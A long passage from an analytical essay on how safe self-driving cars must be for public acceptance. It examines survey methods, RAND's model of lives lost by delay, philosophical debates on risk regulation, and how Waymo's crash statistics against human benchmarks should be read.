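The first survey can't show how often that belief is wrong, because most drivers can be safer than average. Suppose half of all drivers crash at 34% of the average rate and the other half at 166%. Every driver in the safer half could truthfully say that 66% of crashes would disappear if everyone drove like them. Respondents also couldn't rate themselves below average, because the scale began at zero.

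The second survey avoids this problem by asking people to rank themselves. Half put themselves at or above the 76th percentile, but only about a quarter of drivers can rank that high. At least roughly half of those people must therefore have been mistaken, however unevenly crashes are distributed.

But the second survey had a worse problem, because its question didn't match its answer scale. It asked how much safer than the average human a self-driving car would have to be "before you would choose to buy one", but respondents had to answer with the percentage of US drivers the car would have to be safer than before they would *ride* in it. Someone who wanted a car with half the usual risk of death would have had to work out where such a car ranks among American drivers, which almost nobody knows. The top of the scale read "Only if it were 100% safe", which is different from being safer than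 every driver.

The worked example in the question was also inconsistent. It put the average driver's lifetime chance of dying in a crash at 1 in 600, and said that a car "10% safer" would lower it to 1 in 660 and a car "50% safer" to 1 in 1,200. Halving the risk does give 1 in 1,200, but cutting it by 10% gives 1 in 667. If 1 in 660 is right for 10%, then 50% should give 1 in 900. The error is too small to have changed many answers at the low end, but it shows how easy it is to misapply "percent safer", even for people who study it.

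Shariff and colleagues suspect that many people in the first survey misread its scale as a ranking, which would badly undermine the 11% figure. On a ranking, a score of 10 means a car that is safer than only 10% of drivers, so it would be sensible to refuse to ride in it.

Both surveys also let people ask for more safety without having to wait longer for a safer car, pay a higher fare or drive home tired instead. High demands are unsurprising under those conditions. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that the choices were hypothetical and that people often relax quickly once they are inside a self-driving car.

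The surveys asked only about passengers. A resident who would never get into a driverless taxi may still have to cross the road in front of one, and might set a different standard for that. Rafe and Das cite a 2018 study by Hulse, Xie and Galea that found that pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did. People on foot have less reason to compare the machine with their own driving, and instead compare it with drivers who have nearly hit them.

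### Asking about a risk instead of a ranking

Peng Liu and colleagues avoided most of these problems by never asking people to name a level of safety. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?* (2019), Liu, Yang and Xu gave 499 people scenarios with different rates of traffic risk, some for self-driving vehicles and some for human-driven ones, and asked whether the risk was acceptable. The share who accepted it fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the risk. If *A* is that share and *f* the frequency of harm, then

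*A* = *a* − *b* log *f*,

with separate values of *a* and *b* for machines and for humans. Setting the two shares equal gives the pair of risks that people find equally acceptable, and the ratio between those risks is the extra safety they want from machines.

To count as a *tolerable* risk, self-driving vehicles had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, causing 75% to 80% less harm. Under a stricter criterion, the risk that half of the respondents would broadly accept was about one hundredth of the current traffic risk. The standard therefore depends heavily on whether people are describing a risk they would put up with or one they would be happy with.

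As in Kunreuther's insurance study, people judged isolated figures that may have meant little to them. Comparing a group that saw the figures for machines with a group that saw the same figures for humans partly solves this problem, because both groups should have found them equally hard to interpret. The ratio of four or five is therefore more believable than any particular risk that people said they would accept.

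Rafe and Das describe a later experiment by Liu and colleagues with a similar result. Matching the safety of human drivers was far from enough for people to accept a self-driving car.

Reminding people how badly humans drive may do little to lower the standard they set for machines. Rafe and Das tested a related idea with data from the Pew survey. About half of Americans think drivers in their area have become less safe over five years, and 78% call phone use at the wheel a major local problem. Other things being equal, people who were more worried about local driving rated AI slightly better against human drivers. But they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, and people with less enthusiasm for AI tended to rate its driving lower, so the two effects nearly cancelled out.

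This is a correlation in a single survey, so it can't show what would happen if a company ran advertisements about drunk drivers. But it suggests that people who worry about one danger on the road tend to worry about others, including new ones.

### Lives lost by waiting

A high safety standard for self-driving cars can lead to more deaths, because people keep dying in ordinary crashes while engineers try to meet it. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, uses a model to compare policies across 500 possible futures. Introducing the cars early saved more lives in the long run than waiting in all 500, and in most of them it also saved more lives in the near term.

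Two of the futures illustrate the choice.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at first, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Cars become about 90% safer | 2035 | Already so at introduction |
| Years until they cover 80% of US travel | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

On these assumptions, waiting costs about 520,000 lives. A rough calculation shows where they come from. Let *D* be the number of people who would die on the roads each year without self-driving cars, *u* the share of travel those cars cover in a given year, and *r* the fraction by which they cut the death rate. The lives saved are then

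*D* × (*u*₁*r*₁ + *u*₂*r*₂ + … + *u*₅₀*r*₅₀).

Suppose *D* stays at 40,000, the cars' share of travel rises by the same amount each year until it reaches 80%, and the early cars improve steadily from 10% to 90% safer over their first 15 years. Early introduction then saves about 840,000 lives and late introduction about 430,000. RAND's totals are higher, partly because it assumed people would travel more and deaths would rise, but the ratio between the two policies' totals is almost the same.

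The cars save only about 57,000 of those 840,000 lives in the first 15 years, while they are still improving. Being 10% safer than human drivers saves very few people by itself. Almost all of the benefit comes later, because by 2040 the cars introduced early are nearly perfect and have had twenty years to spread.

The result therefore depends on the cars improving after they go on sale. If they stayed 10% safer for the whole fifty years, early introduction would save about 96,000 lives, far fewer than waiting would. They would have to settle at 45% safer to match the late policy. RAND expects improvement because the software learns from the miles it drives, so more cars would mean faster progress. That is plausible, but a city that licenses a barely better car on this basis is relying on a forecast, and a person who rejects the forecast is disputing premise 1.

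The 90% figure is also uncertain. RAND notes that human error causes more than 90% of crashes, and advocates have often concluded that removing the human driver would prevent most of them. Shariff and colleagues object that investigators tend to record human error when they find no obvious fault in the car or the road, that other causes may have contributed, and that machines will make new kinds of mistakes. RAND also points out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety.

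Shariff and colleagues worry that people's standards could defeat a policy of early introduction, since so few say they would ride in a car that is 10% safer. But early introduction doesn't need many riders at the start. In the rough calculation, self-driving cars cover 10% of travel after five years, and by then they are 37% safer than human drivers. If 11% of people were willing to ride at first, that might be enough to keep the process going, provided that they travel a lot and others become less demanding as the cars improve. With too few riders, the cars would drive fewer miles and improve more slowly.

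A bad crash is a bigger threat to the policy of introducing self-driving cars early. Kalra warned that a backlash against even a fairly safe car could halt the industry, which might lead to more deaths than any other outcome. She therefore thought the right moment to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect", although her own model's results supported introducing them early. RAND disclosed that her husband was president and co-founder of Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles, and said this had no influence on the research.

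## Is the resistance a mistake?

If RAND's model is right, refusing driverless cars until they are nearly perfect could lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths. People who insist on waiting are mistaken if they have misread the figures or are acting against their own aims, but they may not be if they understand the figures and care about more than the total number of deaths.

### Values and blunders

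Sunstein makes the best-known case for calling the resistance a mistake in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that fear makes people demand protection from dramatic but unlikely harms, and that more people die as a result because no government can pay for everything. A town that spends $50 million to prevent one expected death from a frightening hazard can't spend the same money to prevent ten from a dull one. Sunstein wanted to leave such choices largely to experts who compare costs with benefits and can't easily be overruled by politicians. He saw nothing undemocratic in this, because he thought governments should respond to people's "values, not to their blunders".

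Kahan, Slovic and colleagues answered in *Fear of Democracy* (2005) that many of these supposed blunders express values. They argued that people tend to form beliefs about risk that fit their picture of a good society, and called this cultural cognition. Egalitarians, for instance, see industry as a source of inequality and tend to think its pollution is dangerous. Individualists, who favour free markets, tend to dismiss the danger.

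Kahan points out in *Two Conceptions of Emotion in Risk Regulation* that the same vivid news can therefore push people in opposite directions. After a school shooting, some Americans become more afraid of guns, while others become more afraid of gun control because the law had stopped the school's staff from bringing their own guns. Sunstein could reply that each group had been carried away by different images.

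Kahan and colleagues tried to separate the two accounts with a survey about nanotechnology, which about 80% of respondents knew little or nothing about. If people rely on feeling because they lack information, those who know more should rely on it less. Instead, they relied on it more, as did people who had just received information from the researchers. Kahan concludes that people need some facts before they can use their emotions to work out where they stand, but doesn't regard the study as conclusive. The information may have just given people something to like or dislike, as the affect heuristic would predict.

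In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, Kahan and Slovic (2006) responded to a rejoinder by Sunstein, who held that cultural cognition is largely a product of people's limited powers of reasoning. If so, the beliefs it produces deserve no more respect than those produced by any other bias. Kahan and Slovic maintained that a democracy can't simply dismiss such beliefs. But they conceded that they had overstated their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

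Sunstein's rejoinder is doubtful as psychology. In a 2017 experiment by Kahan and other colleagues, people had to work out from a small table whether a skin cream worked, and those who were good with numbers did better. When the table was about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped mainly when the right answer suited the person's politics. Limited ability doesn't explain why people who were good with numbers got that table wrong, but they still made an error. How many people a reactor will kill doesn't depend on anyone's idea of a good society, although the decision to build it might.

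### The figures and what they leave out

Sunstein's charge of error is therefore strongest against people who reject premise 1, that the figures are right and honestly given, because they dislike where the figures lead. But experts make mistakes too. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, argues that for an outsider, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be most of the risk. Suppose experts put a yearly risk of death at 1 in a million, and there is a 1% chance that they have overlooked something that makes it 1 in 1,000. The risk per million people is then

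0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 11,

or eleven times the official figure. A resident who thinks the official number too low could be right without knowing any of the science. The weakness of this defence is that the 1% is a guess, and someone who applied it to every reassuring figure would have to fear almost everything.

Hansson also explains why "no detectable harm" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. As a rule of thumb, studies of human populations can reliably detect a hazard only if it raises the rate of a disease by about a tenth or more. If 10% of people already die of that disease, a hazard could kill one exposed person in a hundred without anyone noticing. That risk is far higher than the usual proposals for an acceptable risk, which are 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million.

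Some objections to premise 2, that the figures capture what matters about the risk, are also plain mistakes. A resident might say that a human driver can at least brake. This is wrong as a claim about safety, because the death rate for human drivers already reflects every crash they avoided by braking. But the resident may mean that they would rather take a risk themselves than have a company impose one on them. Hansson thinks this distinction matters morally. The size of a risk doesn't show whether a person hoping to make a fortune is gambling with their own life or someone else's.

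In *Moral Emotions as Guide to Acceptable Risk*, Roeser argues that people often notice such differences through their emotions. Indignation, for example, can alert someone to an unfair risk before they can explain why it is unfair. Roeser cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio's patients, who lost their emotions after brain damage. They still scored well on intelligence tests and knew in the abstract that stealing was wrong, but they treated people badly and took gambles that most people refuse.

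These patients are good evidence that people need emotions to act sensibly, but not that any particular fear has identified a real wrong. Roeser accepts that fear and disgust can reflect phobias or prejudice. In *Ethical intuitions about risks*, Roeser treats intuition as a bad guide to the size of a risk but a possibly legitimate guide to whether it is acceptable. So a passenger's terror is no evidence that the plane will crash. Roeser (2019) adds that people who decide by statistics alone are prone to "complexity neglect", the counterpart of Sunstein's probability neglect.

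### Counting, weighing and blaming

People who reject premise 3, that more lives count for proportionally more, sometimes contradict themselves. In the Vienna experiment, most people wanted every life to count equally, then chose to save most of a small group rather than slightly more people in a large one. That choice was wrong by their own standard, unless they also greatly valued saving nearly a whole community.

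Hansson has a better reason to doubt the arithmetic. If a seat-belt law cuts a region's expected road deaths from 400 a year to 300, about 100 people will be spared, because chance averages out over so many crashes. It doesn't average out for rare events. A town might face a choice between a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 50 people and a 1 in 10 chance of killing one. The expected deaths are 0.05 and 0.1, but most likely nobody dies either way, and Hansson sees no compelling reason to go by the average in a single case. The town might reasonably accept the 1 in 10 chance to avoid any risk of losing 50 people. But a government that made that choice thousands of times would end up with about twice as many deaths. Hansson therefore accepts going by the average as a rule for many decisions, except for catastrophes too large to average out, such as nuclear war.

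Under Premise 4, people may weigh lives against each other and against cost. Those who refuse to do this often do it anyway without noticing, as RAND's analysts did when they left aircrews out of their bomber study. A person who wants to save lives but won't compare costs will probably save fewer. The refusal makes more sense as an objection to who gains and who loses. Hansson complains that in standard risk analysis, a large enough benefit to one person can justify any harm to another. For example, a factory's owners may gain more than its neighbours lose, but the neighbours are still worse off.

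According to premise 5, it doesn't matter who or what causes a death. The victim loses as much either way, and the people who chose the weaker airbag in Koehler and Gershoff's experiment nearly doubled their own risk of dying to avoid a betrayal. But a company that puts thousands of self-driving cars on the road has chosen to expose people to their risks and owes those people a justification. This is a good argument for inspections and compensation, but a weaker one for keeping human drivers, who also endanger strangers.

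### Ten users or ten bystanders

Suppose two technologies each have a million users and cause ten expected deaths a year. Each user gains $500 a year. The first technology endangers only its users, and the second endangers only a million bystanders who never use it. Everyone exposed to either technology has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying from it each year.

At the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million per statistical life, the risk costs each exposed person $142. Both technologies then have the same net benefit:

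1,000,000 × $500 − 1,000,000 × $142 = $358 million a year.

When users bear the risk, each is $358 better off overall. When bystanders bear it, each user is $500 better off and each bystander is $142 worse off. Someone who objects only to the technology that kills bystanders has made no error about deaths or probabilities.

Hansson starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people and looks for conditions that override it. Strictly applied, this right would forbid driving, since every driver endangers strangers who gain nothing from the trip. Hansson therefore proposes that a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but each gets to drive. People who live near a factory might not buy its products, but they might buy from a factory that endangers somebody else. Using the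 technology that kills bystanders would break this rule unless the bystanders got something comparable in return, and a payment of more than $142 each might be enough.

Now suppose that all ten deaths occur among 1,000 neighbours, so that each has a 1 in 100 chance of dying every year. The expected number of deaths stays the same, and the cost in money barely changes, because in Hammitt and Treich's simple model a person would demand about 1,010 times as much money for a risk 1,000 times as large. Most people would think the neighbours' situation is far worse than this small change in cost suggests, and Hansson's rule supports that view.

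Hansson calls the rule preliminary and doesn't specify how much worse a bystander's death is than a user's. Given a choice between 10 deaths among bystanders and 11 among users, many people would protect the bystanders. If it were 10 against 1,000, hardly anyone would. Someone could also count each bystander's death as two or three users' deaths, which changes the weights but keeps the arithmetic.

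### Saving a hundred and killing ten

Suppose next that a change would save 100 people a year in a city of a million but kill 10 others who would have lived. If nobody can tell in advance who the 10 will be, the change lowers every resident's yearly risk from 100 in a million to 10 in a million. All residents then have reason to want it, including those it will later kill. Hansson's rule allows the change, provided its other effects are fair.

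But the city might consist of two equal districts, with the 100 prevented deaths all on the hill and the 10 added deaths all by the river. The risk on the hill falls from 200 in a million to zero, while the risk by the river rises from zero to 20 in a million. The people by the river can correctly say that the city is endangering them to benefit others. Their objection may fail if they have gained from the city's other decisions, but they haven't misunderstood the figures.

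If everyone knows the names of the 10 people the change will kill, many people would refuse it, much as they refuse to push the man off the footbridge. Premise 4 is much easier to accept when everyone shares the risk than when the victims are known in advance, even though the change saves 90 lives on balance in every version.

A useful check for omission bias is to imagine reversing the change. If the city already had the new system, going back to the old one would save 10 people and kill 100. Anyone who opposes the change in both directions is defending whatever system the city already has. They may believe that killing is worse than letting die, but it isn't obvious that keeping human drivers is merely letting people die, because a city that licenses them has also permitted something that kills.

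Hansson discusses a harder case, in which only one repairman can fix a gas leak at a chemical factory, and he has a 90% chance of dying in the attempt. If the factory releases the gas instead, 10,000 neighbours each face a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The expected number of deaths is 10 if the gas is released and 0.9 if the repairman is sent in, yet Hansson argues that a rational person may refuse to send him, because doing so would be unfair to a single individual.

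This is hard to accept even by Hansson's own rule. The neighbours also have a right not to be put at risk, and the repairman at least took a job that involves some danger. If the repairman volunteered, much of the difficulty would disappear. Hansson claims only that releasing the gas isn't irrational, which is much weaker than claiming it is right.

### Would people stand by their reaction?

According to Kahan, the defence of rule by experts assumes that people would disown their fears if they saw that irrational emotion had produced them. Kahan and colleagues expected people to stand by fears that came from their values. This disagreement suggests testing a reaction by explaining to the person what caused it and asking whether they still endorse it. If they don't, the reaction was a mistake by their own standards.

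Some researchers have come close to testing whether people keep a judgment after learning about a bias that may have caused it. Small and colleagues taught people that donors give more to named victims, and those people then gave less to Rokia, a girl named in a charity appeal, though later studies cast doubt on the effect they were taught about. In the experiment by Shariff and colleagues, a lesson on overconfidence lowered people's opinion of their own driving but not the level of safety they demanded of self-driving cars. Either they still endorsed that demand after the lesson, or overconfidence had never caused it.

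Kahan cites a survey in which 87% of people who opposed more gun control said it would be wrong to stop law-abiding citizens from owning guns for self-protection, even if gun control greatly reduced crime. Their objection apparently didn't depend on the effect on crime, although it's easy to say so when the question is hypothetical.

Probability neglect would probably fail the test in most cases. Few of Sunstein's law students would want to defend paying as much to remove a cancer risk as to remove one ten times larger. But a traveller who avoids planes because they expect six hours of terror already knows the cause of their choice and has no reason to change it.

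Dread is harder to classify because it has several causes. Someone who learns that their fear of reactors comes from a disaster film may want to lose it, but a person who fears a nearby reactor because they have no say over it will probably still object.

People have good reason to distrust a company's figures on risk when the company gains from being believed. That distrust should fade once someone with nothing to gain has checked the figures. If it persists, it must have another cause.

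The test gives a mixed result for the refusal to price a life. People who thought economists were pricing particular people, such as their grandmother, may drop the objection when they learn where the figure comes from. Others believe that comparing a life with money is itself wrong, and they could accept Tetlock's explanation of their view as fair and still hold it. They might change their minds, though, if they learned the effects of refusing, such as agencies leaving lives out of their calculations. The test should therefore include an explanation of a reaction's effects as well as its causes.

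The test gives no clear answer when psychologists disagree about what causes a reaction. For example, they may disagree about why people fear nuclear waste more than radon when the risk is the same. The test is also unreliable when the bias itself affects the answer. People who interpret evidence about guns to suit their politics may do the same with an explanation of their own bias.

People can also stand by a reaction that deserves no weight. Kahan suggests that some patients who fear catching HIV from an infected surgeon, but calmly accept larger surgical risks, are expressing disapproval of people they associate with AIDS. A patient who admitted this and kept the fear would pass the test, but the hospital would have no reason to accommodate it. The test therefore identifies reactions that are mistakes by the person's own standards, but a reaction that passes still needs a defence.

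### What each view implies for regulators

If Sunstein is right, regulators should set priorities by costs and expected deaths, and resist public alarm about small risks. He suggests that the best way to calm such fears may be to talk about something else and let time pass, which is poor advice if people already suspect officials of hiding something. To respect people's values, experts would rely on what people pay to avoid risks. But Sunstein's arsenic experiment suggests that those payments reflect the same errors as the fears. Analysts also commonly discard survey answers from people who refuse to name a price, which excludes many of those who reject premise 4.

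Kahan replies that experts have no special insight into the values that laws should express. He wants citizens to take part in decisions, and officials to present the facts in ways that don't threaten anyone's identity. Tradable pollution permits, for example, made it easier for people who favour markets to accept evidence about how to clean the air. He admits that nobody knows whether this approach would work in general. Kahan and colleagues also concede that cost-benefit analysis may have the political advantage of keeping the law out of a bitter contest over whose way of life it endorses.

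Under Hansson's rule, a regulator would have to justify a risk to each person exposed to it, and a large total benefit wouldn't be enough. The regulator would need to know who gains and who is in danger, and might require compensation or a different design. But one badly placed group could block a change that saves many lives, unless the regulator can show that the wider system treats the group fairly. Hansson doesn't explain how to measure that fairness.

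Roeser wants officials to discuss the concerns behind people's emotions, and describes a Dutch dispute over storing captured carbon dioxide at Barendrecht in which they didn't. Experts told worried residents there was no risk, and the residents' concerns were dismissed as emotional. Resistance became so strong that the planners turned to Groningen, a much less densely populated province. People there asked why they should accept what others had refused. Politicians then gave up the plan before anyone had properly debated whether the objections were sound.

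## Telling the public about the safety record of driverless cars

In Barendrecht, experts told residents there was no risk. No company could honestly say that about a driverless taxi, but one company's cars have now driven far enough for outsiders to estimate the risk.

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It estimates that they had 82% fewer crashes in which someone was hurt than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a difference of 841 crashes. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, it estimates a reduction of 95%.

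The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund, made its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covered 2021 to 2024, when Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers counted 64 crashes serious enough for a police report, or 1.28 per million miles, which was 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with injuries, Waymo's rate was 81% lower. The study was only partly independent of Waymo, because the company supplied the mileage and two of the researchers had earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers.

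Austin was the exception, with a Waymo crash rate 3% above that of human drivers. AutoGuide, a site for car enthusiasts, ran the headline *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. But Waymo had driven only 555,000 miles in Austin and had two crashes there, while human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash instead of two, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Two crashes in so few miles are compatible with a true rate anywhere from an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reported an injury crash rate there 84% below that of human drivers.

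### Which crashes count

Companies report their driverless cars' crashes more fully than ordinary drivers report their own. Since 2021, companies have had to report these crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and until mid-2025 that included any physical contact. One report described a car scraping its underside as it turned into a parking lot. Human drivers leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported.

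Teoh and colleagues read the companies' written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its sides. Three of them answered yes, maybe or no, and they settled on an answer when two agreed. A calculation from their counts shows that the choice of which answers to include makes a large difference.

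| Waymo's driverless crashes, 2021–2024 | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash on a public road | 372 | 7.45 | 83% more |
| "Yes" and "maybe" | 64 | 1.28 | 68% fewer |
| "Yes" only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% fewer |

A campaigner could quote the first row and a publicist the last, both from the same reports. The first row is misleading because it compares everything companies must report with what people choose to report. Teoh and colleagues used the middle row, which is the more cautious way to handle the doubtful cases. Their judgments were subjective but fit the evidence on police involvement, which companies had noted in 16% of the "no" crashes and 68% of the "yes" crashes.

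### Building a human benchmark

Waymo mostly avoids this problem by comparing crashes that hurt someone, which companies can hardly fail to report. Its human benchmark is the crash rate of people driving passenger vehicles in comparable conditions, excluding freeways. To calculate it, Waymo starts with police records from the areas where it operates, counts the vehicles in those crashes, and divides by the miles people drove.

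The benchmark for human drivers counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, because a crash between two human drivers belongs on both their records, just as a crash between a Waymo and a human driver belongs on Waymo's. Nationally in 2022, there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Comparing a driverless fleet with the number of crashes per mile would overstate its relative crash rate by about three-quarters.

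Waymo then divides the police figure by 0.68 to account for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, so a fleet that works mainly downtown is compared with a benchmark based mainly on downtown driving. These are the resulting rates of injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
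|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

Waymo's crash rate is similar in every city, but the benchmark for human drivers varies more than threefold, so the reduction in a given city depends mostly on how dangerous its human drivers seem to be. San Francisco has 30% of the miles but accounts for 59% of the avoided crashes (about 498 of 841).

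Teoh and colleagues estimated that human drivers in the San Francisco area have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's estimate of 6.71 for San Francisco. Their area included Oakland and other nearby places, and they did not adjust for unreported crashes. Across all the cities they studied, they put the human rate at 1.49, compared with Waymo's estimate of 3.77. The percentage difference between Waymo's cars and human drivers is still almost the same in both analyses, because Teoh and colleagues also counted fewer of Waymo's crashes. That percentage is more reliable than the crash rates used to calculate it, though some of the agreement may be luck, since the years and cities differ.

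A sceptical reader can test the 82% reduction by making the assumptions less favourable to driverless cars. The reduction falls to 74% without the allowance for unreported crashes, 73% without San Francisco, and 60% without either.

### Empty cars and average drivers

A driverless taxi on its way to a customer has nobody inside who could be hurt, whereas a human-driven car always has at least a driver. About half of the Waymos in the crashes Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at the more serious crashes of driverless cars from several companies. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes where the driverless car was occupied and 14% of those where it was empty, compared with 66% of human drivers' crashes. Empty cars explained about 42% of this gap between driverless and human crashes.

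If Waymo's cars had always carried passengers, and injury crashes had risen in the proportion that Jang's figures imply, the company would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183. That is still about 72% below the 1,024 that the benchmark predicts. This calculation is rough because occupied taxis may drive different routes at different times. Waymo points out that airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and that crashes with airbags are also down by 82%. With all three harsh assumptions combined (every car carries passengers, unreported crashes are ignored and San Francisco is left out), the reduction would be about 38%.

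Whether to correct for empty cars depends on who is asking. A passenger wants to know about cars with passengers in them. A city that wants fewer injured people can count the empty cars as a benefit, unless they add a lot of traffic. At Waymo's rates, its cars would have to drive 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes increased. (Waymo's page says that a rise in traffic of just over 80% would be enough, which is a mistake to its own disadvantage.)

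Critics also object that the average human driver is too low a standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. A careful driver may reasonably want to know how the car compares with careful drivers. Teoh and colleagues consider both comparisons legitimate and warn that beating the average doesn't make a car "safe". Nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers directly, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. But the median person in one of Shariff's surveys rated themselves as having 66% fewer crashes than average. On Waymo's benchmark, such a driver would have about 1.28 injury crashes per million miles, which is still almost twice Waymo's rate.

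*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers in general and 90% fewer than for human drivers of the latest car models. Modern safety equipment evidently explains little of the difference.

Other gaps in the benchmark are harder to fix. Waymo's five areas get almost no snow. The company also can't adjust for time of day, which probably makes its record look worse than it should. Night driving is generally more dangerous, and in the IIHS study 41% of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27% of human drivers' crashes.

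The largest limitation is that all of these figures describe Waymo. Other companies don't publish their driverless miles, and no law requires them to, so a rival that cites "the safety record of driverless cars" is relying on Waymo's record. Teoh and colleagues counted 89 police-reportable crashes for Waymo and 10 for its competitor Zoox, including crashes with a human supervisor on board, but these counts don't show which company is safer. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) explains that a fleet that drives more has more chances to crash, so a count without miles can't separate how well the cars drive from how much they drive.

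### What 82% means for one ride

By Waymo's figures, a five-mile ride has about 3 chances in a million of ending in a crash that hurts somebody, inside or outside the car. With an average human driver, the chance would be about 19 in a million. Waymo therefore avoids one injury crash in about 65,000 rides. No passenger could notice that difference, but a city where people take millions of rides a year would have dozens fewer injury crashes.

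Company publicity tends to make the total more vivid. In a post of 24 September 2026, Waymo called its data "unequivocal" and wrote that "at least 841 people" had avoided injuries. In a footnote, it explains that this assumes at least one injured person per crash. That assumption is reasonable, but "at least" is still a problem because 841 is the middle of an estimated range and could be too high. If only crashes reported to the police were counted, the benchmark for human drivers would be about 696 injury crashes instead of 1,024, and Waymo would have avoided 513 instead of 841. Waymo is more careful on its safety page, where it concedes that no perfect comparison between human and driverless data exists.

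### Why deaths take so much longer to compare

A resident who hears about injuries may well ask about deaths. In *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, NHTSA estimates that 16,750 people died on American roads in the first half of 2026, or 1.02 per 100 million miles. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would lead to 2.8 deaths, so a single crash that killed three people could turn an excellent record into an average one.

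Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report from 2016, show how to work out the miles needed. If a car has a chance *F* of causing a death in any one mile, its chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the car is no deadlier than *F*, it has to drive so far without a death that a car with rate *F* would have managed it only 5% of the time:

(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*).

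At the current death rate, *n* is about 294 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark rate for injury crashes, it is about 800,000 miles. A fleet that never had a crash of either kind could therefore pass this test for injuries within weeks, but for deaths only after years.

A record without fatal crashes can be weak evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. The IIHS study found no fatal crash involving a driverless Waymo from 2021 to 2024, when the cars drove 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same areas were in a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, which works out to 1.1 expected crashes over the distance Waymo drove. Average drivers would have had none over that distance about a third of the time.

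Measuring the death rate of driverless cars takes far longer than showing that it is lower than human drivers'. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths. At the current American rate, that means 9.4 billion miles of driving. Waymo's total mileage grew by roughly 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the company would need more than forty years. If its cars were five times safer than the American average, the measurement would take five times as many miles because deaths would be rarer.

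A fleet of driverless cars could provide decent evidence that it is less deadly than human drivers without driving billions of miles. Suppose it drove 490 million miles and caused one death. At the current rate, we would expect five deaths over that distance, and there would be only a 4% chance of one or none. The result would not show how much safer the fleet was. Some people have concluded from estimates in the billions of miles that nobody can show driverless cars to be less deadly in any reasonable time. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises several of these estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when there are only a few crashes.

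Waymo doesn't list deaths separately, because its cars have driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. That justifies leaving out a percentage, but not the count. Waymo includes deaths in its category of serious injury or worse, where it reports three crashes against a benchmark of 58. Readers have to search the crash records to find out how many of the three were fatal, and they may wonder why Waymo left that number out.

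### A good record and a wary public

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 American adults about driverless cars. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one, including 43% who would be "not at all" comfortable. Only 7% would be extremely or very comfortable.

Among people who had already ridden in a driverless car, that last figure was 40%, compared with 5% of everyone else. This gap doesn't show that a ride changes people's minds, because people who like the idea are more likely to try it, and they tend to live in the few cities where they can. The survey included only about 250 riders, and most of them did not say they were "very comfortable".

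An experiment could separate the two explanations. A company could offer free rides to randomly chosen residents and later compare them with the residents it didn't choose. The comparison would have to include people who declined the rides, because excluding them would reintroduce self-selection.

The figures don't show how many of the 71% have heard of Waymo's record, or would believe it. Even people who know the record may have formed their opinion from a few incidents in the news.

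### Incidents

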